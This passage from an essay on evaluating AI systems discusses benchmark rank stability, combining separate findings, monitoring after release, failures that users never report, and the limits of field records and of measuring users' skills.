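*Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites a well-known 2019 study as showing that rankings deteriorate when the test data change. The study found nearly the opposite. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new photographs from the same source as the original ImageNet test images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order of the models was "almost exactly preserved". The new accuracy followed a simple formula:

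new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A 10-point lead on the old images therefore became a lead of about 11 points on the new ones. The top-ranked model fell to third, though it tied the new leader at 72.2%, and the models in 21st, 30th and 64th place kept their ranks. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones, whereas they should have lost the most if developers had merely tuned their models to the old test set.

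*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result for language models. Paraphrasing the questions lowered most models' scores but left their ranking largely unchanged. A buyer who only wants to know which model is better can therefore sometimes trust a benchmark even if its scores are too high.

Both studies made small changes, though. New photographs from the same website are much closer to the original test than a patient describing a headache is to a medical exam. The ImageNet models also ranged from 21% to 83% accuracy, and it is easy to keep models in order when they are that far apart. Buyers usually choose among a few models near the top. If *r* is the correlation across all models and *u* is the spread of scores among the shortlisted models as a fraction of the full spread, the correlation within the shortlist is roughly

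*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

If a benchmark's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with performance in use across all models, the correlation would be only 0.32 among models whose scores have a quarter of the full spread. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found a similar pattern when it ranked 13 models under several combinations of benchmark and scorer. Models at the top and bottom mostly kept their ranks, while those in the middle changed places.

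### Does a benchmark add anything to a general index?

Some benchmarks imitate paid work, and developers present them as measuring something that academic tests miss. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, tested this claim in two ways and got different results. The study used scores on 12 benchmarks for 96 model configurations from a public leaderboard as it stood in July 2026. Four of the 12 were "economic" benchmarks of professional or agentic work.

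The structural test used factor analysis, which looks for groups of benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together. The economic benchmarks did not form a separate group under the rule Zhu set in advance. One general factor dominated, and about half of its variation was associated with models' release dates.

The predictive test left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation. Using three underlying factors instead raised this to 81% and reduced mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). So the benchmarks contain some information that a single index misses.

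The two results are compatible, because 96 configurations can be too few to establish a separate factor but enough to detect a small improvement in prediction. The improvement is fragile, since it reversed when Zhu used tree-based prediction methods, although those fit the data less well. The three factors also helped to predict the eight other benchmarks, so the extra information isn't specific to economic work. Every outcome was itself a benchmark score, so the study doesn't show whether any of these benchmarks predicts performance in paid work. Two models that roughly tied on Epoch's own index performed differently on its work tasks, which suggests that an index can miss differences that matter to an employer.

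In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested whether 23 models' scores on four popular commonsense benchmarks predicted their performance on eight other tasks that should require common sense, such as recognizing an indirect request. After they controlled for model size and performance on unrelated benchmarks, the commonsense scores were most consistently useful for predicting performance on only two of the eight tasks, which were working out what a character wrongly believes and tracking physical events. The eight tasks had few items, just 31 in one case, so noise may have hidden some real relationships.

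They also tried cleaned-up or paraphrased versions of the four benchmarks. These mostly ranked the models in the same order as the originals and were no better at predicting performance on the other tasks. Removing faulty questions is still worthwhile because it makes the scores more accurate.

### When sound steps don't make a sound chain

Most organizations cannot run a full predictive-validity study, so they tend to combine separate findings. For example, they may conclude that the finished work will be good because a model does well on a benchmark and people catch most of its mistakes. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains how this reasoning can fail even if every finding is correct.

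Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and in a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos from a research tool. Suppose also that the tool misses a controlling case, a precedent that decides the question, in 20% of requests, and the lawyers don't search for missing cases. A fifth of the finished memos are then seriously wrong. These errors would not show up in either study, because the benchmark supplied the texts and the lawyers' study counted only invented citations.

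Reynolds describes vendors that advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools searched trusted databases. When Magesh and colleagues tested two such tools, both hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

The chain can fail even when both studies cover the same tools, requests and errors. In this invented example, one study correctly finds that the higher-scoring tool makes half as many errors, and another correctly finds that lawyers catch 90% of all errors:

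| Per 1,000 drafts from each tool | Lower-scoring tool | Higher-scoring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 200 | 100 |
| Errors expected to remain if lawyers catch 90% | 20 | 10 |
| Share that lawyers actually catch | 99% | 72% |
| Errors that actually remain | 2 | 28 |

The lower-scoring tool mostly invents citations, which lawyers notice. The higher-scoring tool mostly leaves cases out, which they don't. Across both tools the lawyers catch 270 of 300 errors, exactly 90%, but the tool with the better benchmark score produces the worse finished work. In symbols, let *B* be the benchmark score, *D* the state of the draft and *Z* the state of the finished memo:

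P(*Z* | *B*) = Σ P(*Z* | *D*, *B*) × P(*D* | *B*)

The sum is over the possible states of the draft. The lawyers' study estimates P(*Z* | *D*), the average success of review for a given kind of draft, but the chain requires P(*Z* | *D*, *B*), which can also depend on which tool wrote the draft.

A firm can avoid the whole chain by testing finished work directly. Reynolds imagines an Ontario employment-law firm that will accept serious defects in at most 3% of memos after review. It tests one tool on 200 past requests of each type. The results are invented to show how the reasoning works:

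| Request | Defective memos after review | One-sided 95% bound | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this termination clause enforceable? | 1 of 200 | At most 2.35% | Supported |
| The same, with irrelevant cases added to the search results | 2 of 200 | At most 3.11% | Unresolved |
| How much notice is reasonable? | 18 of 200 | At least 5.90% | Rejected |

The firm could reasonably use the tool for termination clauses, as long as neither the tool nor the review procedure changes. But the study doesn't validate the benchmark, because the firm tested only one tool. It would need to test several to find out whether higher scores go with fewer defects. For a buyer with one decision to make, testing the tool directly is usually a better use of money than validating the benchmark.

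### Monitoring after release

A study done before release can go out of date as users, inputs and the system change. Evaluators can keep checking by reading a random sample of real outputs, including those nobody complained about. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a team whose reviewers scored batches of real conversations before and after each software update. After one update in April, the overall quality index rose by 0.20 standard deviations, but the rate of critical failures also rose, by 4.7 percentage points. Anyone who tracked only the index would have recorded an improvement. The team couldn't tell whether the update had caused the failures, because a recording defect could also explain them.

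Staged rollout makes it easier to tell why performance changed. Developers first run the new version in "shadow" mode, in which it processes real inputs but users don't see its outputs. They then give it to a small random share of users while everyone else keeps the old version. Because both versions run at the same time, a holiday or a change in the user population should affect them equally. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) recommends fixing the criteria for moving to the next stage before anyone reads the shadow data, since a team that wants to launch can explain away almost any bad result. In the paper's own example, an error detector was tested this way, and a systematic false alarm was removed before it could alert anyone.

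Small trials can still miss modest changes. If the rate of serious errors rose from 1% to 1.5%, reviewers would have to read about 7,700 conversations from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

Counting complaints takes much less work, but many users never report a failure. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analyzed 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. An AI annotator judged that something had gone wrong in 63% of them. In 79% of those failures, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, and only 12% were clearly visible. Common invisible failures included confident wrong answers that the user accepted and plausible answers to a question the user hadn't meant to ask.

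The exact percentages are doubtful. About 63% of the conversations contained only one message from the user, and someone who leaves after one answer may be satisfied. Among longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%. Two AI annotators agreed well about failures (kappa 0.84) when both worked from the same summary of signals in each conversation, but less well (0.62) when they read the conversations themselves.

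Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old single-message prompts. The newer models failed much less often, but the vast majority of their failures were still invisible. The design almost guarantees the second result, because no user replied to the new answers. The study is good evidence that complaints miss many failures, but weaker evidence about how many they miss today.

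Complaints can fall when a product gets worse. Suppose an old version fails in 10% of conversations and users complain about a fifth of those failures, which gives 20 complaints per 1,000 conversations. A new version fails in 12%, but its answers are more convincing, so users complain about only a tenth of its failures. Complaints fall to 12 per 1,000, and a team that relies on them would wrongly conclude that the product had improved.

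A steady accuracy score can also hide a loss of variety in a system's outputs. In a simulation in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026), accuracy stayed at 0.86 to 0.88 while the variety of outputs fell 6.5-fold. Pandey held accuracy steady by design and cut the number of output categories from 20 to 3, so the result illustrates a possible decline and isn't evidence that one occurred. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) nevertheless cites it as empirical data.

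Pandey describes a similar real case, though without detailed data. A recommendation system still scored well on accuracy while it showed people increasingly repetitive content, and users began to leave sooner. The team confirmed the problem only after one to two weeks, when it deliberately measured variety. Anyone who runs a system that makes repeated suggestions could track variety from the start, since counting categories takes almost no effort.

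### Why field records can mislead

Records from real use may be weaker evidence than they look, because organizations often collect them for purposes other than evaluation. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, use self-driving cars as their example. California required companies to report disengagements, in which a test car stops driving itself, and US regulators collect reports of crashes. Both kinds of report help officials spot problems, but they were not designed to show which company's cars are safer.

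Suppose one company reports 20 crashes over 10 million miles of driving and another reports 5 over 1 million. The first company has the lower crash rate, at 2 per million miles compared with 5. The comparison is still unfair if the first company's cars drove only on quiet roads in good weather.

Lin and colleagues identify four mismatches of this kind. The chatbot examples below are invented, but the same problems apply:

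| Mismatch | Self-driving cars | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | A disengagement may reflect a cautious test policy instead of unsafe driving | A complaint may be about a correct refusal |
| Exposure | More miles bring more chances to crash | More users bring more complaints |
| Domain | One company tests downtown and another in suburbs | One chatbot serves lawyers and another helps with recipes |
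| Capture | Companies differ in how much they learn about each crash | One app has a prominent "report" button and another hides it |

Better data can solve some of these problems. A study by Kusano and colleagues, cited by Lin and colleagues, compared the crash rates of human drivers with those of Waymo's cars over 7.14 million miles without a human driver. The known mileage makes it possible to adjust for how much the cars were driven, but the result applies only to places and conditions like those in the study. Waymo's involvement also creates a common conflict of interest, since the company with the best data has a stake in the result. Because the most severe crashes are rare, showing a difference in their rate can take hundreds of millions of miles.

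Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract". Before comparing systems, evaluators write down the quality they want to compare, the event they will count, the opportunities for that event, the conditions of use, and how the records came about. The contract can't repair bad records, but it can stop people from drawing conclusions the records can't support.

### Measuring changes in users' own ability

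Even perfect records of a system's outputs don't show what happens to the people who use it. Mondal and Bhardwaj propose a "utility" formula that compares what people can do before and after using a system. In their example, an imaginary company is deciding whether to give 5,000 engineers a coding assistant. The vendor reports an 89% success rate on a benchmark and 32% faster completion of tickets. A conventional evaluation would consider only these two figures.

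Under Mondal and Bhardwaj's proposal, the company would first list everyone affected and what each group needs, including junior engineers, security engineers and the customers who use the software. It would then choose abilities to measure, consider how the assistant might change them, and track each group over time, including on work done without the assistant. For example, junior engineers might close tickets faster while getting worse at finding bugs themselves. Mondal and Bhardwaj score each ability separately where possible, because a combined score could hide that loss.

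People also learn from experience, so a before-and-after comparison can't isolate the assistant's effect. Suppose junior engineers can find 50% of planted bugs unaided when the assistant arrives and 58% a year later. The formula gives a gain of 8 points. But if similar engineers without the assistant went from 50% to 65% in the same year, the assistant reduced the first group's improvement by 7 points.

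The company could get that comparison by choosing at random which teams receive the assistant first. But lasting changes in skill may take a year to appear, and by then the company will probably be using a different model.
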